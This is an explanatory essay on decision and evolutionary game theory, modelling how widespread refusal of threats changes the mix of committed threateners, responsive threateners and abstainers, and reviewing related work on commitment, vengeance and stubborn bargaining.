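# How widespread refusal of threats changes the population of threateners

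## What is a blind committer, and how could refusal make such agents rarer?

A blind committer is an agent that threatens everyone it meets, however likely they are to give in, and carries out the threat against anyone who refuses. Most writing on threats in economics and philosophy concerns agents that assess their victims first and make a threat because they expect it to work. If everybody followed the familiar advice never to give in to threats, these agents would find no one worth threatening. It is less clear what would happen to blind committers.

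In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless the householder gives him $10. Schelling remarked that the man is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. If this householder never pays anyone who threatens, a man who asks around first will skip the house. But a man who makes the same threat at every door, and means it, will stab himself and get no money, and the householder will have a bleeding stranger on the porch.

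### Threateners and targets

The man at the door is a threatener and the householder is his target. A target complies if it hands over what the threatener demands, and refuses if it does not. A refuser is a target that turns down every threat, however small the demand. "Threat" here means only a demand together with a statement that the threatener will harm the target if it refuses, where the threatener would also lose something by doing the harm and gain nothing from the harm itself. Schelling distinguished such threats from statements like "I will fight if attacked", with which the speaker may only be telling the other side what he would do anyway. The loss is material: money, injury or lost offspring. An enraged man may well want to go through with the stabbing, but his own injuries still count as a loss.

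A blind committer makes threats without first judging how the target will react. A responsive threatener makes that judgment and threatens only those it expects to comply, while an abstainer could make threats but makes none. A blind committer may still be clever about how much to demand or how to frighten people, and lacks only sensitivity to whether a particular target will comply. Not everyone who binds himself to a threat is a blind committer. Schelling's strategist binds himself because he expects the other side to give way, so he is a responsive threatener, even if he looks just like a blind committer when he has misjudged the target.

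Two claims about refusal conflict. The first is that refusal removes the reason to threaten. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), by Soares and Fallenstein, describes a blackmailer who can predict what an agent will do. If the agent would pay, the blackmailer sends the demand. If the agent would refuse, the blackmailer has nothing to gain, so the agent does better to adopt a policy of refusing before anyone knows whether a demand will come. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Soares, extends this idea to a general theory of choice, in which an agent acts as it would have committed itself to act, without needing to have made the commitment.

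The opposing claim is that an agent that never considered how its target would respond will make the threat anyway, and then carry it out. Schelling saw this difficulty from the target's side. Obstinacy protects a target if the threatener learns of it before committing himself. Once the threatener is committed, "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town", and if both have committed themselves, both lose.

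Each claim is true of the agents it describes. The effect of widespread refusal on the number of threats therefore depends on how many threateners are of each type, and on whether refusal changes those numbers.

### Prediction, learning and selection

Refusal can reduce threats when a threatener predicts that the target will not pay and so makes no threat. This case makes refusal look attractive because nobody is hurt. Deterrence here depends on accurate prediction, since a threatener who mistakes one refuser in a hundred for a payer will still threaten that one. Prediction does not deter a blind committer, because even an accurate forecast does not affect what it does.

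Refusal can also make blind committers rarer through learning. A threatener who fails, and is worse off for carrying out the threat, may give up the practice and so stop being a blind committer. Other people may see this happen and decide not to copy it. An agent whose disposition really is fixed cannot learn from failure, but onlookers can, and the type then becomes rarer because it gains fewer new members than it loses.

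Selection can remove blind committers from a population without any of them noticing or responding to refusal. If types that do badly leave fewer offspring, go bankrupt or land in prison, their share of the population falls even though no member changes its behaviour.

Refusal can make blind committers rarer, but targets bear some of the harm. A threatener that predicts refusal doesn't make the threat, whereas learning and selection work only after threats fail, and a blind committer carries out its failed threats. The target who refuses therefore gets hurt while helping to make the type rarer, and most of the benefit goes to people the threatener would have threatened later.

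### How the shares change

Evolutionary game theory is the branch of mathematics that describes such changes. It treats a population as a set of types, each with a fixed way of behaving, and follows their shares over time. Its best-known tool is the replicator equation, under which a type's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. With only blind committers and abstainers present, it reads

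dx/dt = x(1 − x)(B − A)

where x is the share of blind committers, B is their payoff and A is the abstainers' payoff. The sign of B − A gives the direction of change. The factor x(1 − x) makes change fastest when the types are equally common and very slow when either is rare.

The replicator equation covers learning as well as selection. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) notes that successful behaviour may spread by inheritance, learning or copying. If people occasionally compare themselves with someone picked at random, and switch to that person's behaviour with a probability proportional to what they would gain, the replicator equation describes the spread of behaviour exactly, even without births or deaths.

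This example uses invented numbers to show the effect of refusal. A complying target hands over v = 10. The threatener loses c = 5 by carrying out a threat and k = 1 by judging a target. A target loses h when the threatener carries out a threat against it. The refusal share r is the fraction of targets that refuse. In this example, responsive threateners never misjudge anyone.

| Type | Target complies | Target refuses | Average if 10% refuse | Average if 80% refuse | Average if all refuse |
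|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind committer | 10 | −5 | 8.5 | −2 | −5 |
| Responsive threatener | 9 | −1 | 8 | 1 | −1 |
| Abstainer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When few people refuse, the blind committer does best, because nearly everyone pays and judging them first would waste money. At 80% refusal, the blind committer loses money while the responsive threatener still makes a little. The exact point at which this changes depends on v, c and k. When everybody refuses, the abstainer does best.

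How quickly blind committers become rarer depends on how many targets refuse and on honest income. Suppose that every threatener also earns 20 a round from honest work, that half are blind committers and half abstainers, and that each type's share is multiplied every round by its own payoff divided by the average. If all targets refuse, blind committers earn 15 and abstainers 20, so the blind committers' share drops from 50% to 43% after one round and to about 5% after ten. If 80% of targets refuse, it is still about 26% after ten rounds. If honest income were 100 instead of 20, a loss of 5 would be a much smaller fraction of income, and the share would be about 37% after ten rounds even if all targets refused.

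Targets are harmed while blind committers become rarer. Suppose there are 100 threateners and each blind committer makes one threat a round. In the fast version of the example, where all targets refuse and honest work pays 20, blind committers carry out about 245 threats over those ten rounds, and a target loses h each time.

When every target refuses, abstaining works better than blind commitment, whatever the mix of threateners. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that if more successful types always grow faster than less successful ones, a type that does worse than some other type in all circumstances will dwindle towards zero. It may never reach zero, though, and the result assumes that nothing keeps adding new members. Hofbauer and Sigmund also give a version of the equation with a small constant immigration term, under which no type ever vanishes. They need the term for a proof, but it is also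 a fair description of a world in which some people turn up with fixed and violent dispositions for reasons unrelated to whether threats succeed. Below, "the residue" means the share of blind committers that remains after refusal has become general.

The related idea of evolutionary stability goes back to John Maynard Smith and George Price in 1973. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, explains an evolutionarily stable strategy as one that, once prevalent, earns more on average than any rare alternative. When all targets refuse, abstaining is stable against blind commitment, because a few blind committers arriving in a population of abstainers would earn 15 while the abstainers earned 20, and would disappear. Abstaining is not stable against a responsive threatener who loses nothing by judging targets, because that agent sees that each target is a refuser, does nothing, and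 earns the same as an abstainer.

When payoffs are equal, selection favors neither type, and their shares change only by chance or error, which is called drift. Targets can drift too, because in a world without threats a person who would pay is no worse off than one who would refuse. Small differences in payoff act much like no difference. *The Evolution of Morality and the Role of Commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) points out that selection removes very harmful mutations quickly, while mildly harmful ones can linger. Blind committers who lose little by carrying out their threats would linger too. If c is set at 0.1 in the example, with honest income back at 20 and all targets refusing, their share is still about 49% after ten rounds.

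### Why anyone would be committed in the first place

Evolution seems unlikely to produce an agent that harms itself for no gain. The usual explanation for such agents begins with Schelling, who argued that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, and the seller can see this, so the seller must choose between $16,000 and no sale. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled getting the idea as a graduate student while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. If both sides can bind themselves, the one who does so first has an advantage, which is the worry behind the "commitment races" between AI systems that Kokotajlo (2019) described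 in *The "Commitment Races" problem*.

People seldom have such a bet available. The economist Robert Frank proposed in the late 1980s, most fully in his book *Passions Within Reason*, that emotions serve the same purpose. According to Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, anger prompts people to punish a cheat however much they lose by it, when cool calculation would lead them to let the matter go. Akdeniz and van Veelen illustrate the advantage with a game in which one player proposes how to split 4 euros and the other accepts or rejects, with both getting nothing after a rejection. A responder who will accept anything is offered almost nothing, while one known to reject any offer below 2 euros gets 2. Being disposed to reject low offers therefore benefits a responder, provided that proposers can tell, even though actually rejecting an offer is always a loss.

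Frank's argument lacked a model in which such dispositions could compete until Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari provided one in 1992. In their method, later called the indirect evolutionary approach, evolution acts on preferences instead of behaviour. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) describes the two steps. People choose whatever best satisfies their preferences, and the material results of those choices, which may differ a good deal from what the people wanted, determine which preferences become more common. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, applied the method to retaliation after an injury that can no longer be undone, and found that an inclination to retaliate can spread.

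Alger gives an example of two people fishing in the same lake. If both care only about their own catch, each puts in an effort of 4 and earns 16. If one is replaced by a spiteful person, who also wants the other to do badly, and the other can see this, their efforts change. The spiteful person fishes harder, at about 4.52, and the ordinary one cuts back to about 3.87 because fishing now yields less. The spiteful person then earns 16.02, slightly more than the 16 that ordinary people earn with each other, so a few spiteful people can become more common in an ordinary population.

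That gain comes entirely from the other person cutting back. If the ordinary fisher always stayed at 4, then by Alger's formulas the spiteful one would choose 4.5 and earn 15.75. This is less than ordinary people earn with each other, so the spiteful preference would become less common. Staying at 4 would reduce the ordinary fisher's payoff by only about 0.02 compared with the best reply. A refuser on the porch may suffer a much larger loss.

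## How much refusal makes threatening unprofitable, and for which threateners?

In the earlier example, threatening everyone was the most profitable strategy when 10% of targets refused, but it lost money when 80% did. We can use algebra to find the refusal rate between these at which each way of threatening becomes unprofitable. The model below is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. It has three types of threatener and two types of target, who meet at random.

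### Three thresholds

As before, v is what a complying target hands over, c is the cost of carrying out a threat, k is the cost of judging a target and r is the share of targets that refuse. The average payoffs per encounter are

blind committer: (1 − r)v − rc

responsive threatener: (1 − r)v − k

abstainer: 0

The first two payoffs share the term (1 − r)v, because both types collect from every complier they meet. They differ only in the loss subtracted from that term, which is rc from suffering refusals under blind commitment and k from avoiding them under judging. Blind commitment therefore beats judging when rc < k, or r < k/c. Judging beats abstaining when r < 1 − k/v, and blind commitment beats abstaining when r < v/(v + c).

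Let v = 0.2, c = 0.1 and k = 0.02, which are the earlier example's values divided by fifty and so give the same thresholds. Let a target lose h = 0.6 when a threatener carries out a threat. If the unit is a year of the target's income, complying costs a fifth of a year's income and suffering the threatened harm costs three fifths. With these values, blind commitment beats judging at refusal rates below 20%, judging beats abstaining below 90%, and blind commitment beats abstaining below about 67%.

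| Refusal share | Blind committer | Responsive threatener | Abstainer | Best type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0 | Blind committer |
| 20% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 | Blind and responsive tie |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0 | Responsive threatener |
| 80% | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0 | Responsive threatener |
| 95% | −0.085 | −0.01 | 0 | Abstainer |

As refusal spreads, responsive threateners first replace blind committers. Abstainers replace both only when refusal is nearly universal, so it takes much more refusal to end threats altogether than to make blind commitment a poor choice. If half of all targets refuse and only responsive threateners are left, the other half still lose 0.2 each time, but nobody gets hurt. The 67% threshold decides the outcome only where there are no responsive threateners, because they otherwise get ahead of blind committers long before refusal reaches it.

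Judging targets also has to take little enough of a threatener's payoff. If k is above vc/(v + c), about 0.067 with these numbers, responsive threateners do best at no level of refusal, and blind committers give way directly to abstainers. Judging helps most when 67% of targets refuse, where a responsive threatener earns about 0.047 more than either of the others. It helps least when nearly all targets behave alike. McNamara, Stephens and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness*, found the same in a model where a player decides whether to trust a partner and can first give up some payoff to see how that partner behaved on several earlier occasions. When partners varied little, players who always trusted or never trusted did better than those who looked, because there was little to learn.

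### When refusing pays

Targets have something to gain or lose as well, and their choices determine r. A target that always complies loses v to every active threatener, blind or responsive. A target that always refuses loses nothing to responsive threateners, who see that it will refuse and move on, but it loses h to every blind committer. Abstainers cost neither of them anything. If b is the share of blind committers among active threateners, a complier loses v per threatener and a refuser loses bh on average, so refusing pays when

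b < v/h

With v = 0.2 and h = 0.6, the limit is one third. If 20% of active threateners are blind committers, a refuser loses 0.12 per encounter and a complier loses 0.2. If half are, the refuser loses 0.3 and would do better to give in.

This limit is lower when threateners can do more damage. If the harm were 2 instead of 0.6, refusing would be worthwhile only while blind committers made up less than 10% of active threateners. Larger demands raise the limit because refusing them saves more.

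The comparison leaves out how refusal benefits later targets, so self-interested targets will refuse less than would be best for targets as a group.

### The tipping point

Blind committers do better than responsive threateners when fewer than 20% of targets refuse, and targets do better by complying when more than a third of active threateners are blind. Compliance and blind commitment therefore reinforce each other. Refusal and responsive threatening do too, since more refusal favors responsive threateners, and those threateners leave refusers alone.

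With abstainers set aside for the moment, two replicator equations describe the changes:

db/dt = b(1 − b)(k − rc)

dr/dt = r(1 − r)(v − bh)

Both right-hand sides are zero when r = k/c = 0.2 and b = v/h = 1/3. There, blind and responsive threateners earn the same, refusers and compliers lose the same, and nothing changes. But this balance is unstable. If refusal rises a little above 20% while the blind share is at or below one third, blind committers become rarer, which makes refusing more attractive, so refusal rises further. If refusal falls below 20% while the blind share is at or above one third, the population moves the other way until every target complies and every threatener is a blind committer.

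Mathematicians call such a balance a saddle, because a ball on a saddle-shaped surface can roll towards the middle from the front or back but then falls off to one side. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of evolutionary models, lists the possible outcomes when two populations with two behaviors each play only against one another. The threat model belongs to one group of these games, the Saddle Class, which has an unstable mixture in the middle and two stable states in opposite corners. No game of this kind can have a stable mixture under the replicator equation. Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games*, explain that under the stricter definitions an evolutionarily stable state has only one behavior on each side.

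On the refusal side of the balance point, the population first moves toward responsive threateners facing a growing share of refusers. Refusers lose nothing there and compliers lose 0.2, so refusal keeps spreading. Once more than 90% of targets refuse, threateners gain too little from judging targets to cover the loss from doing so, and abstainers take over. By then almost no blind committers remain, though they harmed targets who refused them along the way. Abstainers don't spread near the balance point, because both kinds of threatener earn 0.14 there and abstainers earn nothing.

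Many populations start with one condition favoring refusal and the other favoring compliance. Suppose half the targets refuse, but 40% of the active threateners are blind committers. Blind committers do worse than responsive threateners, so their share falls. Refusers also do worse than compliers, so refusal falls too. If the blind share drops below one third before refusal drops below 20%, refusal recovers and becomes general. Solving the two equations shows that this happens when half the targets refuse and the blind share starts below about 46%, as it does here. With 10% refusing, the blind share must start below about 28%.

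These figures assume that targets and threateners adjust equally fast. If targets adjust ten times as fast as threateners, the dividing line at 50% refusal drops from 46% to about 37% blind committers, and the population with 40% blind committers now ends in general compliance, because the targets give up before blind committers become rare. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* mentions a similar case in biology, the Red King effect, in which the more slowly evolving of two cooperating species gets the larger share of the benefits. It also gives examples in which either predators or prey can come out ahead. In the threat model, fast adjustment can also help targets. With only 10% refusing at the start, it makes general refusal more likely, because refusal can spread before blind committers do.

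The trust model of McNamara and colleagues shows that behavior in a population can stay varied even when gathering information reduces a player's payoff. When players could look at two or more earlier decisions, the population often kept two kinds of partner, one entirely untrustworthy and the other fairly trustworthy. Both kinds survived because some players trusted everyone, which rewarded cheating, and others checked first, which rewarded a degree of honesty. This mix of partners kept checking worthwhile. Responsive threateners don't maintain a similar mix among targets. They take from compliers and spare refusers, so they remove the compliers who made judging targets profitable.

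### Refusing by chance

A target that always refuses suffers the full harm whenever it meets a blind committer. The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed that a target instead give in to an unfair demand often enough to avoid most of this harm, but not so often that making the demand is profitable.

The idea first appeared in Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In its example, two agents can earn 12 points each by cooperating, or 8 each if talks fail. The first thinks 12 each is fair, while the second thinks it deserves 13 and the first 11. Yudkowsky suggests that the first agent refuse the 11–13 split but accept one that gives it 10 and the second agent 11. Both then get more than 8, but the second gains nothing by insisting on its own idea of fairness, since it would have got 12 from the equal split.

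Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, applied this to the division game described earlier, played with $10. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair and the proposer demands $6. The responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so the proposer expects slightly less than the $5 it could have had by asking for half. If that probability is 83%, the proposer expects $4.98 and the responder $3.32, whereas both would get nothing if the responder always refused. The responder accepts a $7 demand with a probability slightly further below 5/7, so that the proposer expects less the more it demands.

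Refusing an unfair offer only some of the time costs the responder much less than always refusing it, but it also deters much less. A proposer who demands $6 instead of $5 loses 2 cents on average, compared with $5 if the responder always refuses. That small loss can become a gain if some responders accept more often. In an example from *Ultimatum Game*, most responders accept $3 out of $10 with 70% probability, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, while a few "doves" accept it with 90% probability, which gives $6.30. A proposer who can't tell them apart should offer $3 if more than one responder in 14 is a dove. If the other responders always refused, offering $3 would be profitable only if more than about 79% of responders were doves.

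People in laboratory experiments punish low offers more harshly than Yudkowsky's rule requires. As he reads the experiments, a proposer's expected takings fall by roughly 80 cents for each dollar they cut from their offer, whereas his rule would reduce them by only a few cents. He suggests this harshness could make sense where proposers sometimes meet doves.

Threats differ from the division game in two ways. A threatener who makes no threat gets nothing, so a target only has to keep the threatener's average return below zero, rather than below a fair share. The threatener also loses c if a threat fails. If a target complies with probability q, a blind committer earns qv − (1 − q)c on average, which is below zero when q < c/(v + c). In the model, this limit is one third. The more a threatener loses by carrying out a threat, the more often a target can give in while keeping threats unprofitable.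 If Schelling's visitor wants $10 and minds a stab wound as much as losing $990, the householder could pay him almost 99% of the time and he would still lose on average.

Suppose that all targets in the model comply 30% of the time, and that responsive threateners know this rate but can't predict any single decision. The table compares this case with outright refusal. For the last three rows, the population starts with equal numbers of blind committers and abstainers and follows the replicator equation until the blind committers have dwindled away. The figures in those rows are relative to outright refusal, which is set to 1.

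| | All targets always refuse | All targets comply 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Blind committer's payoff | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Responsive threatener's payoff | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Target's average loss per blind threat | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Total blind threats | 1 | 10 |
| Total blind threats carried out | 1 | 7 |
| Total losses of targets | 1 | 8 |

Responsive threateners stay away under both chance refusal and outright refusal. Under chance refusal, each threat from a blind committer hurts the average target 20% less than under outright refusal. But blind committers lose so little that they take ten times as long to disappear, so targets as a group lose eight times as much in total. In this model, outright refusal always leads to the smallest total loss if low payoffs are the only thing that makes blind committers rarer.

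Refusing with some probability looks better against a threatener who works out the likely return before committing to the threat, because he has no reason to accept even a small average loss. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a post explaining Yudkowsky's rule, raises the case of a proposer who chose a demand before learning who the responder was. The announced probabilities then come too late to change the demand, and the responder still has to decide whether to carry out the refusal.

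Yudkowsky would treat a deliberately built machine differently from a fact of nature. If someone designed a robot to reject anything below $9 out of $10, a proposer should offer it $9 at most 55% of the time, because people would otherwise build more such robots. But nobody should turn down a field's harvest because the amount of grain is "unfair". Blind committers are like the robot whenever their number depends on how much they earn, even if nobody designed them. Any who become blind committers for reasons unrelated to earnings are like the field, and refusing them doesn't deter others of their kind.

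Outsiders also can't easily check whether a target really decided by chance. *Probabilistic Negotiation* gives a first-hand example in which an employee told a manager in advance how likely the employee was to stay in the job after each possible performance grade, with a 90% chance of staying after an average one. The grade was average, and a ten-sided die came out in favor of staying, but the manager did not watch the roll. A frightened target could also roll unobserved, pay every time, and claim that the die had decided it.

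### What the results depend on

Threateners in the model incur a loss, c, when they carry out a threat. If c is smaller than the loss from judging a target, responsive threateners can never overtake blind committers. When c is 0.01 instead of 0.1, blind commitment stays profitable until more than 95% of targets refuse. Each target would then usually do better by complying, since most threateners it met would be blind committers. If threateners gain by carrying out threats, perhaps because others hear about it, blind commitment stays profitable even if every target refuses.

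These results also depend on responsive threateners judging targets perfectly. Suppose they instead misjudge 10% of refusers and 10% of compliers, and carry out the threat when they mistake a refuser for a complier. They then do best between about 36% and 84% refusal, a narrower range than the original 20% to 90%. Responsive threateners now harm some refusers too, so refusing is better than complying only when blind committers make up less than about 23% of active threateners, instead of 33%. The tipping point still exists, but a population needs more refusers and fewer blind committers to pass it.

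Under random matching, every threatener faces the same average refusal rate, but real refusers may be clustered. If everybody refuses in one town and everybody complies in another of the same size, half of all targets refuse, yet a blind committer in the second town never meets a refusal. Responsive threateners do best at 50% refusal only if the refusers are spread evenly.

The model also gives every threatener one encounter at a time. A responsive threatener that skips a refuser might use the time saved to look for another target, which would make judging targets more profitable. That advantage could shrink as more threateners did the same, if each complier had a limited amount to give. The review *Recent models for adaptive personality differences* describes a similar effect in animals that sample their surroundings before choosing where to feed. As more animals sample, each gains less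 from finding the best patch, so animals that save the effort of sampling can persist alongside them. Blind committers might survive alongside responsive threateners in the same way.

Finally, threateners and targets are separate populations here, so blind committers never meet each other. *Evolutionary games on graphs* shows how this separation can affect the outcome of a contest over territory in which each animal can fight or yield. If any animal may meet any other, the population settles into a stable mixture of fighters and yielders. If owners meet only intruders, the mixture is unstable even though the payoffs are the same, and eventually one side always fights and the other always yields. *Evolution of extortion in structured populations* describes a related problem in a repeated game of cooperation and cheating. An extortionist can outdo any single opponent, but extortion becomes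 unstable once it has been widely copied. If blind committers could also be targets, they would face one another's threats.

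## Do stubborn bargainers survive in models where their share evolves?

A stubborn bargainer insists on a fixed amount of whatever is being shared and walks away if the other person won't agree. Economists have modeled how common such bargainers become when successful ways of bargaining spread, and these models are the closest to the question about blind committers. A stubborn bargainer who asks for a lot behaves much like a blind committer, since it makes the same demand of everyone and both sides lose if the other person refuses. In most of these models everybody belongs to one population, so stubborn bargainers also meet each other.

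The models build on the Nash demand game, in which two players each ask for part of a fixed amount. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) sets the amount at 10 and allows demands of 3, 5 or 7. If the two demands add up to 10 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, we assume they get nothing. A population in which everyone asks for 5 is stable, because a newcomer who asks for 7 never gets a deal and one who asks for 3 gets only 3. A mixture of 3s and 7s can also last. If three in seven agents ask for 3, those asking for 7 get a deal three times in seven and earn 3 on average, the same as those asking for 3. About a third of meetings then end without a deal. Agents who ask for 7 survive in this mixture only because others ask for 3, and the mixture is less likely to evolve than the equal split.

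### Obstinate and sophisticated agents

So far every agent makes the same demand whoever it meets. Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, called such agents obstinate and added sophisticated agents, who adapt to what they expect the opponent to do. Agents can recognize each other's way of bargaining when they meet. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, explain that a sophisticated agent asks for everything an obstinate opponent leaves, and that two sophisticated agents split the pie equally. With a pie of 10, the agent in each row earns:

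| | Meets modest | Meets fair | Meets greedy | Meets sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest (asks for 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fair (asks for 5) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Greedy (asks for 7) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Sophisticated | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

A fair agent refuses a greedy agent's demand for 7 by still demanding 5, while a sophisticated agent complies by demanding only 3. If everyone is sophisticated, all earn 5, but a greedy newcomer earns 7, so greedy agents spread. If some agents are fair and the rest sophisticated, all still earn 5, but a greedy newcomer gets nothing from the fair ones, so it does better than the others only if fewer than two in seven agents are fair. A newcomer who demands nearly the whole pie does better if fewer than half are fair.

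Fair agents must therefore be the majority to keep out every kind of greedy newcomer. Dawid and Dermietzel report that Ellingsen's stable populations are exactly those in which more than half the agents are fair and the rest are sophisticated. Every meeting in these populations ends in an equal split. In a working paper also called *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1995) says that fair agents accept any share of at least half and reject anything smaller.

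Greedy agents disappear from these populations because enough others refuse them, but the refusers lose out by refusing. A fair agent gets nothing from a greedy one, whereas a sophisticated agent gets 3. A sophisticated agent never does worse than a fair one in the table, and it does better whenever the opponent asks for something other than 5, so sophisticated agents gain on fair ones while greedy newcomers are dying out. Once the newcomers have gone, the two types do equally well and their shares drift.

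Dawid and Dermietzel simulated this process with 100 agents who copied successful agents and occasionally switched to a random strategy. Without sophisticated agents, the population soon settled on the equal split and stayed there. With them, the equal split lasted for long periods but sometimes broke down. In one run of 50,000 rounds, sophisticated agents replaced many of the fair ones shortly before round 20,000, though everyone still got half. Around round 23,000, a few agents appeared who demanded the entire pie. They took everything from the sophisticated agents, multiplied, and soon had only each other to bargain with, so nearly every meeting failed. The equal split took almost 10,000 rounds to return.

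These breakdowns were shorter when agents could see more of the other agents. In one set of simulations, agents who copied the most successful of five randomly chosen agents earned 0.297 on average, out of a possible 0.5, compared with 0.46 for those who copied the most successful agent in the whole population.

In Khan (2018), *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining*, people follow some rule for responding to a sample of past demands, rather than having a fixed demand from birth. An equal split is still the only outcome in which no newcomer with a different rule can do better than the existing population.

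### When the pie varies

An obstinate agent who asks for 5 takes little risk if the pie is always 10. But if the pie varies, a fixed demand will sometimes be too large. Ellingsen described this as a trade-off between commitment and flexibility. A committed agent can get more from a flexible opponent, but it misses deals that a flexible agent would have made.

Suppose, in an invented example, that the pie can be any size between 5 and 15, all equally likely, and that only sophisticated agents see its size before asking. If everyone is obstinate and asks for 5, bargaining fails whenever the pie is smaller than 10, which is half the time, so the average payoff is 2.5. A sophisticated newcomer takes whatever is left after its opponent's 5, which averages 5, twice what the others earn. As sophisticated agents spread, obstinate agents can profitably ask for more, because most of their opponents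 will settle for what is left.

This population settles at about 81% sophisticated agents and 19% obstinate agents who ask for about 6.8. About 9% of meetings end without a deal, either because two obstinate agents meet or because the pie is too small to meet one obstinate agent's demand. An agent who asked for only 5 would earn about 4.3 in this population, while both surviving types earn about 4.7.

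Ellingsen also found that sophisticated agents and greedy obstinate agents coexist in sufficiently noisy environments, with some probability of conflict. The amount of noise needed depends on the details. In the example, sophisticated agents benefit from any uncertainty because they can see the pie for free. If seeing it were costly, a little uncertainty wouldn't justify the cost. Khan reports that some perturbation of the pie in Ellingsen's model leaves only fair agents.

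Greedy agents survive in the noisy case by exploiting other agents' flexibility, which is useful to those agents for other reasons. Targets of threats may have similar reasons to stay flexible. A person who can't always tell an extortionist from someone collecting a real debt would lose a lot by refusing every demand that came with a warning. If such people remain common, blind committers will keep finding someone who pays.

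### When being rational costs something

The sophisticated agents in the table face no payoff penalty for being sophisticated. In *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, Abreu and Sethi (2003) assumed instead that rational players face a penalty, however small. They proved that a population can then be stable only if it includes some players who are not fully rational, such as bargainers who never settle for less than a certain amount.

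Suppose, for example, that everyone is rational and any two players immediately agree to split a pie of 10 equally. If being rational lowers a player's payoff by 0.1, each earns 4.9. A stubborn newcomer who always insists on 5 gets the same deal without that reduction, so the newcomer earns 5 and the stubborn type spreads. A smaller reduction would slow the spread but not prevent it, because the newcomer loses nothing by being stubborn.

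Players in Abreu and Sethi's model can't observe whether an opponent is stubborn or rational. They refuse by holding out, which shrinks the amount left to divide. A rational player may therefore pretend to be stubborn, hoping that the opponent will give in sooner. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) found that laboratory participants imitated stubborn bargainers when the experimenters introduced them. Counting the people who refuse to budge would thus overstate the number who really are committed.

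The types that survive together must all earn the same, or the more successful ones would replace the others. If bargainers who insist on 5 always get an immediate deal, those who insist on 7 must lose an average of two sevenths of their demand to delays and failed deals, so that they also earn 5. Rational players must earn the same as the other types after subtracting the cost of being rational, so they must earn more before it is subtracted. Since each type's earnings depend on whom it meets, only certain combinations of types and population shares satisfy these conditions.

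Ellingsen's table can illustrate this if the population has only greedy and sophisticated agents and the greedy ones ask for at most 7. If g is the greedy share and s is the cost of being sophisticated, greedy agents earn 7(1 − g) and sophisticated agents earn 5 − 2g − s. These are equal when g = (2 + s)/5, so greedy agents make up 40% of the population if sophistication is free, 50% if it costs 0.5 and 60% if it costs 1. In this model, s works like k, the cost of judging a target in the threat model.

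Friedman and Singh (2006), in *Equilibrium Vengeance*, used essentially the same equal-earnings condition to study people who give up earnings to harm anyone who betrays their trust. In one of their examples, when more than 75% of people are vengeful, partners try to cooperate with everyone. The vengeful then earn 0.760 and the others 0.855, because the vengeful give up earnings to punish partners who cheated by mistake. When between about 14% and 75% are vengeful, partners cheat people who seem unlikely to retaliate, so the vengeful earn 0.665 and the others earn nothing. Selection therefore pushes the vengeful share toward 75% from both sides. The model has a second long-run outcome, in which vengeful people have died out and people avoid trusting anyone.

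Abreu and Sethi's result is compatible with very different amounts of conflict. According to the working-paper version of *Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining*, stable outcomes range from immediate agreement to the loss of everything being bargained over. The share of stubborn players is highest when either almost nothing or almost everything is lost. A population with many stubborn bargainers can therefore have almost no conflict if their demands are compatible.

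### Moderate toughness

Bargainers can also be stubborn to different degrees. *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (Heifetz and Segev, 2004) models people who develop a bias when they bargain. A tough seller comes to believe her goods are worth more to her than they are, and a tough buyer comes to believe they are worth less to him than they are. Their opponents see this bias and adjust to it. Refusal here means turning down a sale, including some sales that would have left the tough party better off.

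*Market Design with Endogenous Preferences* (Heifetz, Segev and Talley, 2004) applies the model to a sale in which the goods are worth between 0 and 1 to each side. Each side names a price, and they trade if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Even without any bias, each tries to get a better price, so they trade only if the goods are worth at least 0.25 more to the buyer than to the seller. The table shows the results for different biases, calculated from the paper's formulas.

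| Seller's bias | Buyer's bias | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.074 | 0.051 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.025 | 10% |

A slightly tough seller does better than an unbiased one, whether the buyer is unbiased or tough. Against a tough buyer, an unbiased seller would earn only 0.051. A very tough seller loses too many sales. When both have a bias of 0.1, neither would gain by becoming tougher or softer. Heifetz and Segev proved that populations move toward a moderate level of toughness like this from a wide range of starting points. Very soft and very tough bargainers both disappear, and everyone ends up poorer than if nobody had been tough.

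Toughness is not profitable in every market. The stable bias is positive only if each side's average profit per completed sale is below one third. If people already trade only when the profit is large, losing some of those sales costs too much.

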